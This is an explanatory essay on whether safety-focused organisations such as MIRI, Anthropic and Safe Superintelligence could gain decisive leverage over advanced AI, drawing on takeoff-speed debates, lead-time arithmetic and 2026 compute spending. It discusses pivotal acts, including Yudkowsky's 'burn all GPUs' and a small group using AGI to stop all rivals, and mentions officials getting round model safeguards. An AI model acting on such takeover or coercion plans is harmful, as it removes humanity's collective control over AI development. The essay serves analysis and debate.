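# Can a safety-focused organisation gain decisive leverage over advanced AI, and how does confidentiality affect the answer?

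## What would decisive leverage over AI development be?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. Since 2000, people worried about such harm have founded organisations whose stated main purpose is to reduce it. Some of these safety-focused organisations study the problem from outside the industry, and others build AI themselves. A few have hoped to change how the whole industry builds its most powerful systems. It is hard to judge whether any of them could do so, partly because they or their rivals keep much of the evidence confidential.

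Two organisations stand near the ends of the range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned in 2013 to mathematical research on how to make very capable AI reliable. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy examined MIRI closely in 2016 and put its budget at about $2 million a year. MIRI has grown since then but is still a small nonprofit, and it expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 (MIRI, 2025).

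Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning it trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. It listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and by the close of trading investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

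A yearly budget and a market value are different quantities, so a ratio between them means little. The two organisations share some history. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of four technical advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

### From influence to domination

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This definition suits the weakest kind of power, influence, which small organisations can have. Open Philanthropy credits informal conversations with MIRI as one reason it investigated the risks of advanced AI and eventually made them a focus of its grants. MIRI had this influence even though Open Philanthropy thought poorly of its technical research. The funder decided against giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for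 two years and instead gave $500,000, partly in recognition of its early work in describing the value alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people want.

Veto power is the ability to stop something that somebody else wants to do. The US Commerce Department used it against Anthropic in June 2026. The department barred foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release, and the order forced a shutdown (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and a day later both models were expected to return to their users (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export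 controls on key Anthropic models*). The department held back a leading developer's newest products for less than three weeks, but it did not decide how Anthropic would train its next model or what its rivals would release.

Decisive leverage is enough influence to settle whether or how anyone builds advanced AI. Nobody has it today, so the clearest example is a failed plan for another technology. A reader of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, brought up the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to give a United Nations body control of all nuclear power and nuclear weapons technology. That body would have had decisive leverage over nuclear technology if the Soviet Union had agreed, but the Soviet government refused because it expected the other members to outvote it. The AI counterpart might be an international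 agency whose licence every developer needs, or a company that sets conditions on the use of an essential method that only it has.

Bostrom's term, decisive strategic advantage, means far more. In his definition, which Mateusz quotes in work done at Convergence Analysis, it is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for whoever holds it "to achieve complete world domination". The usual example is the United States in 1945, when it alone had the atomic bomb, but even that is disputed. One of KatjaGrace's readers argued that an unscrupulous United States could have bombed Soviet cities and then dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. KatjaGrace thought the scenario plausible for the United States as a whole, "a large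 fraction of the world", but much harder for any small group within it.

Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough, either. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the stronger side did not get the political result it wanted. Another of Mateusz's examples is North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a weaker comparison than the wars because no industrial state has wanted much from it.

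Whoever had a decisive strategic advantage would presumably also have decisive leverage over AI development. But an organisation could have that leverage without the wider advantage, as a licensing agency would if it controlled how developers build AI and nothing else. So even if no small group will take over the world, a safety-focused organisation might still be able to determine how developers build a particular technology.

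Leverage also depends on who holds it. KatjaGrace, summarising Bostrom, distinguishes the people who work on an AI project from the people who control it, and at Anthropic control has several layers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A safety purpose in a charter is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do under pressure. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), expects the real test to come if and when the public benefit "becomes costly".

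### Four routes

Safety-focused organisations have described four ways of getting from good intentions to leverage.

- An organisation can build the decisive system first, or help a suitably careful project to do so; this was the core of the path to a good outcome that MIRI (2017) thought likeliest.
- It can supply an idea that others need, as MIRI hoped to do by sharing its insights with the leading developers.
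- It can lead by example from the frontier, which is what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top".
- It can inform or persuade governments and the public, the work to which MIRI turned in its 2024 strategy update.

An organisation can follow several at once. Amodei's essay is itself an example: the head of a frontier developer uses it to propose legislation.

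### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Claims about influence are claims about a difference between two worlds, only one of which anybody gets to see. Dahl put the idea into a formula, and it carries over directly to organisations:

counterfactual influence = P(outcome | the organisation acts) − P(outcome | it does not)

Here P(outcome | the organisation acts) is the probability of the outcome if the organisation acts. In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it and the chance stays at 1%, the difference is zero, and asking gives Dahl no power over Jones's reading. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, the difference is 0.98. The maximum is 1, when one party always gets another to do something it would never otherwise have done. Decisive leverage is a difference close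 to 1 in whether or how developers build advanced AI.

Suppose, as an invented example from AI, that the outcome is every frontier developer letting outside evaluators test its models before release. With a certain safety organisation at work, the probability is 0.60. Without it, the probability would still be 0.45, because insurers, legislators and other groups are pressing for the same thing. The organisation's influence is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, which may be an excellent return on its budget but is far from decisive. Assuming that the organisation never prevents adoption that would otherwise happen, three out of four cases of adoption would have happened without it, though its supporters will be tempted to credit it with the whole success.

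The difference can also be negative, whatever the intent. Dahl imagines a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which prompts the boy to go swimming instead. Open Philanthropy similarly believed that MIRI's way of presenting the alignment problem had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it. Amodei concedes a different negative effect for Anthropic: a leading company can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

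Weighing gains on one outcome against losses on another requires a judgement about how much each outcome matters. Dahl asked who has more power, a professor who can make ten students sit a Friday examination or a police department that keeps half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought the question had no answer without some way of making the two relationships comparable. The same problem arises in judging the leverage of an organisation that makes outside testing more likely but also brings dangerous AI sooner.

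The words "it does not" can also mislead. Amodei claims that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which "we didn't exist". In that world, many of Anthropic's researchers would presumably have worked at rival companies, making those companies faster, or perhaps more careful. A narrower comparison, between Anthropic taking a certain step and not taking it, is easier to reason about but less useful for judging whether founding the company was a good idea.

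### Four tests for the evidence

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its present capability. To be useful, the lead must be long enough for the work the developer needs to do. A company eight months ahead that needs a year of safety work must either cut the work short or let a rival pass. KatjaGrace reports that leading projects in the historical cases Bostrom considered were between a few months and a few years ahead. The lead may also shrink while the company is using it. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, the researcher Paul Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will usually still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined.

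One test of leverage is whether rivals change what they do. Praise from competitors and joint statements are weak evidence because they demand little of the rival. Better evidence would be a rival accepting a burden it had previously avoided. Dahl adds two conditions that sound obvious but that people often neglect: the influence must come before the response, and there must be some connection between the two parties. He describes a company president whose senior staff instantly follow every new policy, until an investigator finds that the head of sales suggested each policy to the president beforehand. When two AI companies adopt the same practice a few months apart, the later one may have copied the earlier, or both may have been responding to the same regulator.

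One test of decisive leverage is whether the organisation can stop something that others want, which is different from refusing to take part. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its AI. The company refused, and the Pentagon then declared it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a penalty to keep a limit on its own products, but it does not show that Anthropic can stop a customer from going to another supplier. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June was an example of the stronger power to stop what others want.

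An organisation has leverage over AI development only if developers act differently than they would have without it. Dahl gives the example of a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he doesn't control the traffic, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the cars down a side street does have power over them, because most would have gone straight on. Likewise, an organisation doesn't show leverage by being the first to announce a safety practice that was already cheap, popular or about to become law, because developers would have adopted it anyway.

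Some of these tests are harder to meet than others. An organisation has real influence if its rivals copy it and would not have acted otherwise, even if it can't stop anything. It has decisive leverage only if it can stop its rivals, has a lead long enough to make their choices irrelevant, or has something they need so badly that they accept conditions to get it.

### What secrecy hides

Each test needs evidence, and organisations withhold different kinds of evidence. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", because a developer can disclose or withhold its science and source code, what its systems can do, and its goals, in any combination.

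When an organisation keeps its results secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it has found anything, and so whether it has an idea that others need. This happened on a small scale during Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI. MIRI submitted five pieces of work and asked the funder to keep one confidential, a then unpublished result on "logical induction", which concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. MIRI thought this result more impressive than its older work, but because it was confidential, none of the funder's eight outside academic reviewers assessed it. Two people reviewed it for the funder after hearing a presentation. The confidentiality was temporary, and MIRI was discussing the result publicly by the time Open Philanthropy described the grant. Two years later, MIRI made nondisclosure the default for its research.

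Secrecy about capabilities makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far ahead a company is. If a company has a stronger model than any it has released, a rival's public model can make the two look level even when the company is a year ahead. A company can also hint at a lead it does not have. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities would help societies prepare, but would also show a government when and where to step in, which some developers may not want.

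Plans are the third thing an organisation can hide, and the hardest for outsiders to reconstruct, because an unused plan leaves no trace in a product or a paper. A company with a year's lead might use it to do safety work, gain market share or help one government against another, and its capabilities would look the same in all three cases. Sometimes there may be no plan to hide, which is difficult to distinguish from a secret plan from outside. Mateusz found that most advocates of an American race to powerful AI advise getting there first but do not discuss what the winner should then do.

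## How could a small group come to decide how advanced AI is built?

In its December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI said the most likely way it could see for very capable AI to turn out well was for a single careful project to have a technological lead. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If the argument is right, one project could decide how AGI is built, a matter on which governments and rival companies might never agree.

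### The chain from a good future back to today

MIRI worked backwards from the outcome it wanted. It asked what would most likely have brought that outcome about, then asked the same about each answer until it reached something people could do now. The resulting chain has eight steps.

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. Before that, there is a stable period in which people gain the knowledge and judgement to choose well. MIRI thought that anyone who rushed to fix one idea of the best future would make catastrophic mistakes.
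3. The stable period cannot start until the acute risk period ends. This is MIRI's name for the time in which AI that someone builds could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.
4. Ending the acute risk period takes a technology that removes the danger. MIRI thought several future technologies might do, but named none.
5. The likeliest way to get the technology soon enough is to have AGI systems do the science and engineering. They would work on a small set of assigned tasks and have no open-ended goals.
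6. For this, developers must build a "minimal aligned AGI", a system that reliably does what they intend and has no more ability than the tasks need.
7. Such a system has two preconditions. An "operationally adequate" project must have a technological edge (7a), and its developers must understand which problems each part of their system is solving and how the parts interact (7b).
8. Leading researchers must steer early towards designs that are easy to understand and align. MIRI expected that making most other designs safe afterwards would take years.

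MIRI thought AGI might come from anything between a Silicon Valley startup and a large multinational collaboration. But the chain means that even a small group could be decisive, because a project with the right technology could end the acute risk period by itself, without its rivals' agreement. MIRI's researchers call this a pivotal act.

In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the list described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world" if things went well. Some readers had taken it for MIRI's own plan. MIRI was working on the last step, early steering towards suitable designs, and was not trying to develop AGI. Bensinger also explained that by "minimal aligned" MIRI meant that developers should put enormous effort into safety and keep the system's abilities to a minimum, since each extra ability is one more thing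 to align. Other readers had taken the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", and thought developers could do a little safety work and then launch.

On Bensinger's account, then, the deciding group would be somebody else, and MIRI would only supply it with ideas.

### What an adequate project needs

MIRI listed seven criteria for an operationally adequate project: strong operational security, research closure (the ability to keep results inside), trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources and a high priority on alignment work. It believed no existing project met them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had written a fuller version in November 2017 for an AI researcher who asked what a good project would look like. It appeared in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He grades each dimension by level, and a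 token effort falls far short of an adequate one.

| Quality | Token effort | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Opponents of the very idea of aligning AI do not hold power | The whole command, board included, understands the danger and lets technical leaders prepare to erase the AI |
| Research closure | Staff can avoid publishing, at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff learn only what they need to know |
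| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Common good | Leaders do not openly praise dictatorship | Leaders commit to preserving people's values and rights, and do not act on every idea that seems good |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI does not obey automatically | A technical lead who can invent new safety measures has almost unlimited authority |
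| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over anyone else |

The demands for secrecy follow from Yudkowsky's prediction that the leading project would spend at least a year with a system it could not yet safely use to protect the world, but that anyone who stole the code could use to destroy the world by removing the safeguards. He guessed that a rival who learned only the key ideas could build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labour. He also warned that mergers dilute quality, since a project that screens its staff thoroughly would bring unscreened people into the building by joining one that does not.

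He cared so much about the leaders' values because the leaders would keep their power after the first success. He expected the first usable AGI to be too limited to defend anyone against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Its operators would therefore have to stop everyone else from building one, and every later use of such powerful AI would need their consent. At that point, decisive leverage over AI would be close to a decisive strategic advantage.

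In 2017 he thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the obvious candidate for an adequate lead, though it fell short on the other qualities. He thought OpenAI was further behind in several respects. He wrote that, with enough money, he would try to found a separate organisation from the OpenAI researchers who could pass a screening. A group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, though without any such screening.

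### Why a small group might be enough

The traditional reason for expecting one group to win is a fast takeoff, a jump from unremarkable AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or months. A fast takeoff turns a short lead into a huge difference in ability. If AI capability, on some invented scale, doubles every year, a developer six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 26 doublings, which makes the developer about 67 million times as capable.

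A small group could get ahead of large companies, which can buy far more computing power, if the crucial ingredient is an insight that needs little of it. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that this may be the case, and calls the scenario a "brain in a box in a basement". He doubts that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will ever reach superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. His main evidence is the brain. One brain design, specified by a fairly small genome, enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, and nobody yet knows how it works.

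His figures are far outside the usual range. He guesses that somebody could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip. He thinks it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the new method's first impressive result to superintelligence, whereas *AI 2027* assumes millions. The whole change might take anywhere from no time to two years.

A small safety-focused group could in principle discover how to train superintelligence, but so could almost anyone. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of actors worldwide could train it once they knew the method. The discoverer would have decisive leverage only while the method stayed secret, and he thinks a group far in the lead, with excellent secrecy, could slow things down for safety by "months at best".

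The brain is good evidence that a much more efficient way of learning exists, but it does not show that the discovery will come all at once or that a gaming chip will be enough. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely appear in sudden leaps. In reply, one reader estimated a probability of about 3% for a strict version of the scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before anyone better equipped gets there. That reader also noted that people who expected gradual progress had correctly predicted massive investment in AI beforehand.

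### If progress is gradual and shared

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, thinks that ability grows mostly through many small improvements, which firms buy, sell and copy from one another. In his view, nobody makes most of the improvements, so nobody gets far ahead. Paul Christiano also expects a smooth takeoff. He forecasts that the world economy will double over four years before it first doubles in one, so governments and rivals will have plenty of warning.

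Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project might still gain a decisive advantage. He reasoned that at several points during and after the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. A single modern warship could defeat entire fleets of the previous type. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about 4 months and 3 years.

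Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a company might keep one by hoarding its discoveries. Such a company can use everything others publish as well as its own secrets, so it doesn't need to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Secrets can also last long enough to matter, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Given a takeoff of this kind, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to dominate the world.

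He later realised that he had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. Suppose that the field produces 100 important ideas a year and a company is three years ahead, with 300 ideas its rival lacks. If progress then speeds up tenfold, the field produces 1,000 ideas a year, and 300 secret ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 3,000 secret ideas, and its stock will not grow nearly that fast if most new ideas are public. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching one from 3 years to 30 in the twentieth century.

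Christiano raised a different objection, that a company hoarding all its technology gives up the sales income that would pay for computing power and licences to other firms' inventions, and so should fall behind. Kokotajlo replied that investors and rich parent companies often fund unprofitable projects for years, but granted that in an economy growing very fast, this year's wealthy investor might be relatively poor in three years. A government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project, and Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war.

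So the argument from a soft takeoff is strongest for very large organisations. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company would probably become able to dominate if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began. A handful of people might control such a company, so a small group could still decide how advanced AI is built. A nonprofit with a few dozen researchers could not gain that power by hoarding its research.

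### A lead long enough to use

Whichever way takeoff goes, being ahead helps a careful project only if it has time to be careful. The condition is

L > S + T

where L is the lead, S is the extra time the project spends on safety beyond what its rivals spend, and T is the time it needs to turn its capability into the outcome it wants.

Yudkowsky considers a two-year lead adequate and expects at least one year of dangerous waiting, which leaves the project at most a year to use its system. In his summary of the same criteria, he asks only for a lead of "1+ year", which might leave no time at all. Even a two-year lead is useless if the project has chosen a design that takes three years to make safe. This is why MIRI cared so much about steering early towards suitable designs.

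The condition also shows how an outside research group could matter without building anything. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading project has a 14-month lead but needs 18 months for extra safety work and 4 months to act, which leaves it 8 months short. If earlier research by others had cut the safety work to 9 months, the project would need only 13 months and would finish a month before its lead ran out. In Byrnes's scenario, nearly all the safety work would have to be done beforehand, because the leader could hardly stop to do it.

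A law could have a similar effect by requiring every developer to do the same safety work. S would then fall to zero, because it counts only the extra time. A theft can have the opposite effect by cutting L from years to weeks overnight. The required lead depends on the other developers as much as on the careful one, so no project can calculate it from its own progress alone.

### Multiplying the steps

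The chain of steps is also long, and any step can fail. Five of these steps are that leading researchers choose designs that people can align, an adequate project comes into being, it gets a long enough lead, it builds a minimal aligned AGI, and it uses that system to end the acute risk period. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Someone could therefore think each step is more likely than not and still have to expect the whole plan to fail.

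One reply is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the previous steps have succeeded, and success at one step may make the next much easier. If leading researchers have already chosen safer designs, the world presumably takes the danger seriously, so an adequate project is more likely to appear. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the other four then has a 90% chance, the total is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33% instead of 3%. This reply doesn't work against someone whose 50% estimates already took the earlier successes into account.

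A second reply is that the chain is only one route. In a footnote, MIRI itself said there were other paths to a good outcome, less likely but still worth some of the world's resources. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. Real routes are less independent, because every route that relies on aligned AGI fails if aligning AGI turns out to be impossible in the time available.

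MIRI's chain described how a good outcome would probably come about if one did, not how likely one was. Someone who gave a good outcome a 10% chance and thought 60% of good outcomes would follow the chain would give the chain a 6% chance overall.

The same arithmetic limits what an organisation can achieve by working on one step. If research like MIRI's raised the first step's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the overall chance would rise by about 6.6 percentage points if the other four steps were each at 90%, but only by about 0.6 points if they were each at 50%. Either gain might be very valuable if human survival is at stake, but neither is decisive leverage.

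### The case against planning a pivotal act

If every step succeeds and a careful group has its minimal aligned AGI, it must then decide what to do with it. Yudkowsky's stock example, from his essay *AGI Ruin*, is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He has said he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He argues that no gentle version exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop a reckless company from building a dangerous one six months later.

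Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless developers align it very carefully. He also agrees that if other projects are allowed to continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. But he denies that the first group should therefore shut the others down by force. He argues that long before the group has AGI, it will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation.

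His more original claim is that the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. A laboratory that plans to sabotage its competitors must hire people willing to do so, and those people will find it hard to cooperate with anyone outside. They may also distrust new colleagues who do not share the plan. If the laboratory gains a powerful technology, it will be under pressure to use it before anyone can interfere. Word of the plan also gets out, partly through departing staff, and gives rivals a reason to race and to fear for their own safety. A pivotal plan may therefore make the time condition harder to meet, because frightened rivals speed up and shorten the lead the plan depends on.

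Critch objects to AI developers preparing to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he does not object to humanity having that ability. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many states and companies each build part of the protection. His example is a network of devices that disable computers running rogue AI with an electromagnetic pulse. One institution might design the devices, and others might install them in their own territories.

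Yudkowsky replied that this sounds milder only because it is vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused, and he asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices. That is a fair demand, because spreading the work over many institutions does not remove the coercion, though it does mean that no single laboratory decides when to use it. Critch said only that such a process would be safer and more practical than a unilateral act, not that it would succeed.

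Much of the dispute is about whether outsiders will listen. One reader told Critch that nobody plans a unilateral act if they think the United Nations is persuadable, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch answered that disasters involving powerful AI were becoming easier for everyone to imagine, so people who had given up on persuading some group should reconsider. The US Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 partly supports him, since a government did intervene quickly, but the restriction was brief and fell far short of preventing unsafe AGI everywhere.

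Another reader suggested that technical and political ability can substitute for each other, and Critch welcomed the idea. A group with unlimited technical power could act without anyone's permission, and a ruler with unlimited political power wouldn't need technology, but any realistic plan needs some of both. This explains why the small-group argument is so sensitive to takeoff speed. If technology can do less for a group in a short time, the group has to persuade more people.

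### Did MIRI have a plan of its own?

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had often said that "we" must create a human emulation with nanotechnology designed by a "genie" AI. A human emulation is a working copy of a person's brain in a computer, and nanotechnology here means machines built at the scale of molecules. The idea is attractive partly because very fast copies of capable people could monitor the world's AI projects and intervene precisely, without destroying chips en masse.

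Soares thought Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered but said she had misunderstood him. He had meant humanity when he said "we", and he recalled trying to clear this up at the time. The emulation was his best concrete idea for what a limited, safely aligned AGI could do, but he was not very confident in it. He wanted every AGI research team, not just MIRI, to think concretely about pivotal acts.

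Taylor replied that she had offered the emulation as an example, not a fixed plan. She also said she had not specified which small group would take over the world, or claimed that it had to be MIRI. She updated her account to link to Soares's comment. Both described MIRI's leaders as discussing how some small group might use AGI to end the acute risk period. They disagreed about how firm the idea was and how naturally a listener would have assumed that the group was MIRI.

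Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of a 2013 meeting between MIRI's leaders and three outside critics, including Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, offers a little earlier evidence. Asked what MIRI was doing and why, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing safety results to some random AGI project 30 years later, because a safe system would have to be built with great care from the ground up. He said the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement", as long as the project showed far more concern than any he could then see. Karnofsky, who had criticised MIRI at length the year before, asked whether it should be thinking mainly about building its own AI, perhaps with a partner, instead of publishing research for everyone.

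By 2017, Bensinger had clearly stated that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. A private document Yudkowsky wrote that year complicates this statement without contradicting it. Discussing where a project could find the right alignment mindset, he wrote that success "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he allowed for a project under Christiano. MIRI could still have hoped that its leaders would be given technical command of the project that built AGI, even if MIRI did not build it.

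## Does AI development in 2026 leave room for a small organisation to lead?

When MIRI published its chain of steps in 2017, nobody knew what the leading systems of the 2020s would cost or how quickly rivals would catch up with one another. There is now a good deal of evidence on both, and most of it suggests that a small organisation would struggle to lead.

### What the frontier costs

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have spent about $1.1 trillion on data centres, chips and power since 2023, according to the Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026). The same report gives a forecast of another $745 billion for 2026, or about $2 billion a day.

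Their commitments for later years are even larger. An earlier count by The Next Web put the four companies' total at nearly $2.4 trillion (*Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*). By late October 2026, the total for the four and Oracle had passed $3 trillion (The Next Web, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). These totals are a loose measure of AI spending because they include leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. But they suggest that a newcomer with money would find much of the coming capacity taken. Morgan Stanley's analysts found $1.1 trillion of promised payments on data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

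The industry often measures computing power by the electricity it uses. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, that OpenAI started the year with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less. He expected both to finish it above 5, and put the cost of computing power at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. If that is the price for a year, 5 gigawatts cost $50 billion to $75 billion annually. At that price, MIRI's whole budget for 2025 would have rented half a megawatt or slightly more.

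The companies that earn the most per megawatt of computing power can pay the most for more of it. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take 40% to 50% of the world's new computing power in 2027 and to control most of the usable total by the end of 2028. He said two things could slow them down. Other owners can make money from their chips too, so prices might have to reach $25 million to $50 million per megawatt before those owners gave up so large a share. Developers also earn less per megawatt while they hold back their best models, which he said both companies were doing.

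Anthropic started small and did reach the frontier, but it got there by becoming one of the largest companies in the world.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is the best test of whether a company can lead while staying small. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to release nothing before it. Their plan is close to the careful, closed project that MIRI had in mind.

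SSI has raised money easily. It had 10 staff and no product when it raised its first $1 billion, according to Peers's *What SSI's $5 Billion Valuation Really Means*. It raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount that Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to Verdict. The three rounds add up to about $8 billion, the total given in FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), though Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. Either total is very large for a company of about 50 people, but the four big technology companies together spend about that much in four days.

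SSI does not publish how much computing power it has. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the deal would let SSI increase it "by an order of magnitude", or roughly tenfold, but did not give the starting point. The forecaster FutureSearch expects SSI to have about 0.25 gigawatts in 2028, at most a twentieth of what Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have in 2026. At Patel's prices, SSI's 0.25 gigawatts would cost $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion a year, so even if SSI still had all $8 billion and spent it on nothing else, the money would last two to three years.

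By 25 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product or paper. One of its investors, Gavin Baker, had said a model was coming in August, but none appeared. FutureSearch now gives a 3% chance that SSI will publish anything in 2026 and a 40% chance that it will have published nothing by the end of 2028.

SSI promised silence, so its silence is only weak evidence that the research has failed. The best evidence of success is Nvidia's investment, because people competent to judge the work saw it first, through what Nvidia called "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, and Globes thought Nvidia would probably get its money back that way. Nvidia has made a similar deal with another young company, Thinking Machines Lab, which plans to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems. As a supplier, Nvidia can afford to back several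 laboratories without being confident in any of them.

SSI wanted to avoid market pressure but has partly failed. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left to join Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Globes reports that some investors want to see progress towards a product, though it gives no direct evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) lists Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google is a rival developer, among SSI's backers. Sutskever himself has become less sure of the plan to go straight to superintelligence. Asked in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He thought the work might take too long, and that people would not understand powerful AI until they saw it.

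### Can better ideas make up for less computing power?

In the same interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that a laboratory like his does not need the most chips, because some of the field's most important ideas needed very little hardware. Researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current era of AI in 2012, on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips, which he compared to about two modern ones.

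He also thought that rivals have less to spend on research than their budgets suggest. They need much of their computing power for inference, the running of finished models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and they divide what remains among many products and lines of research. SSI, which had raised $3 billion by then, could put nearly all its resources into one line of research.

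Dwarkesh Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference. That was more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that OpenAI's research was fragmented. He may be right, but it is hard to believe that fragmentation wastes so much.

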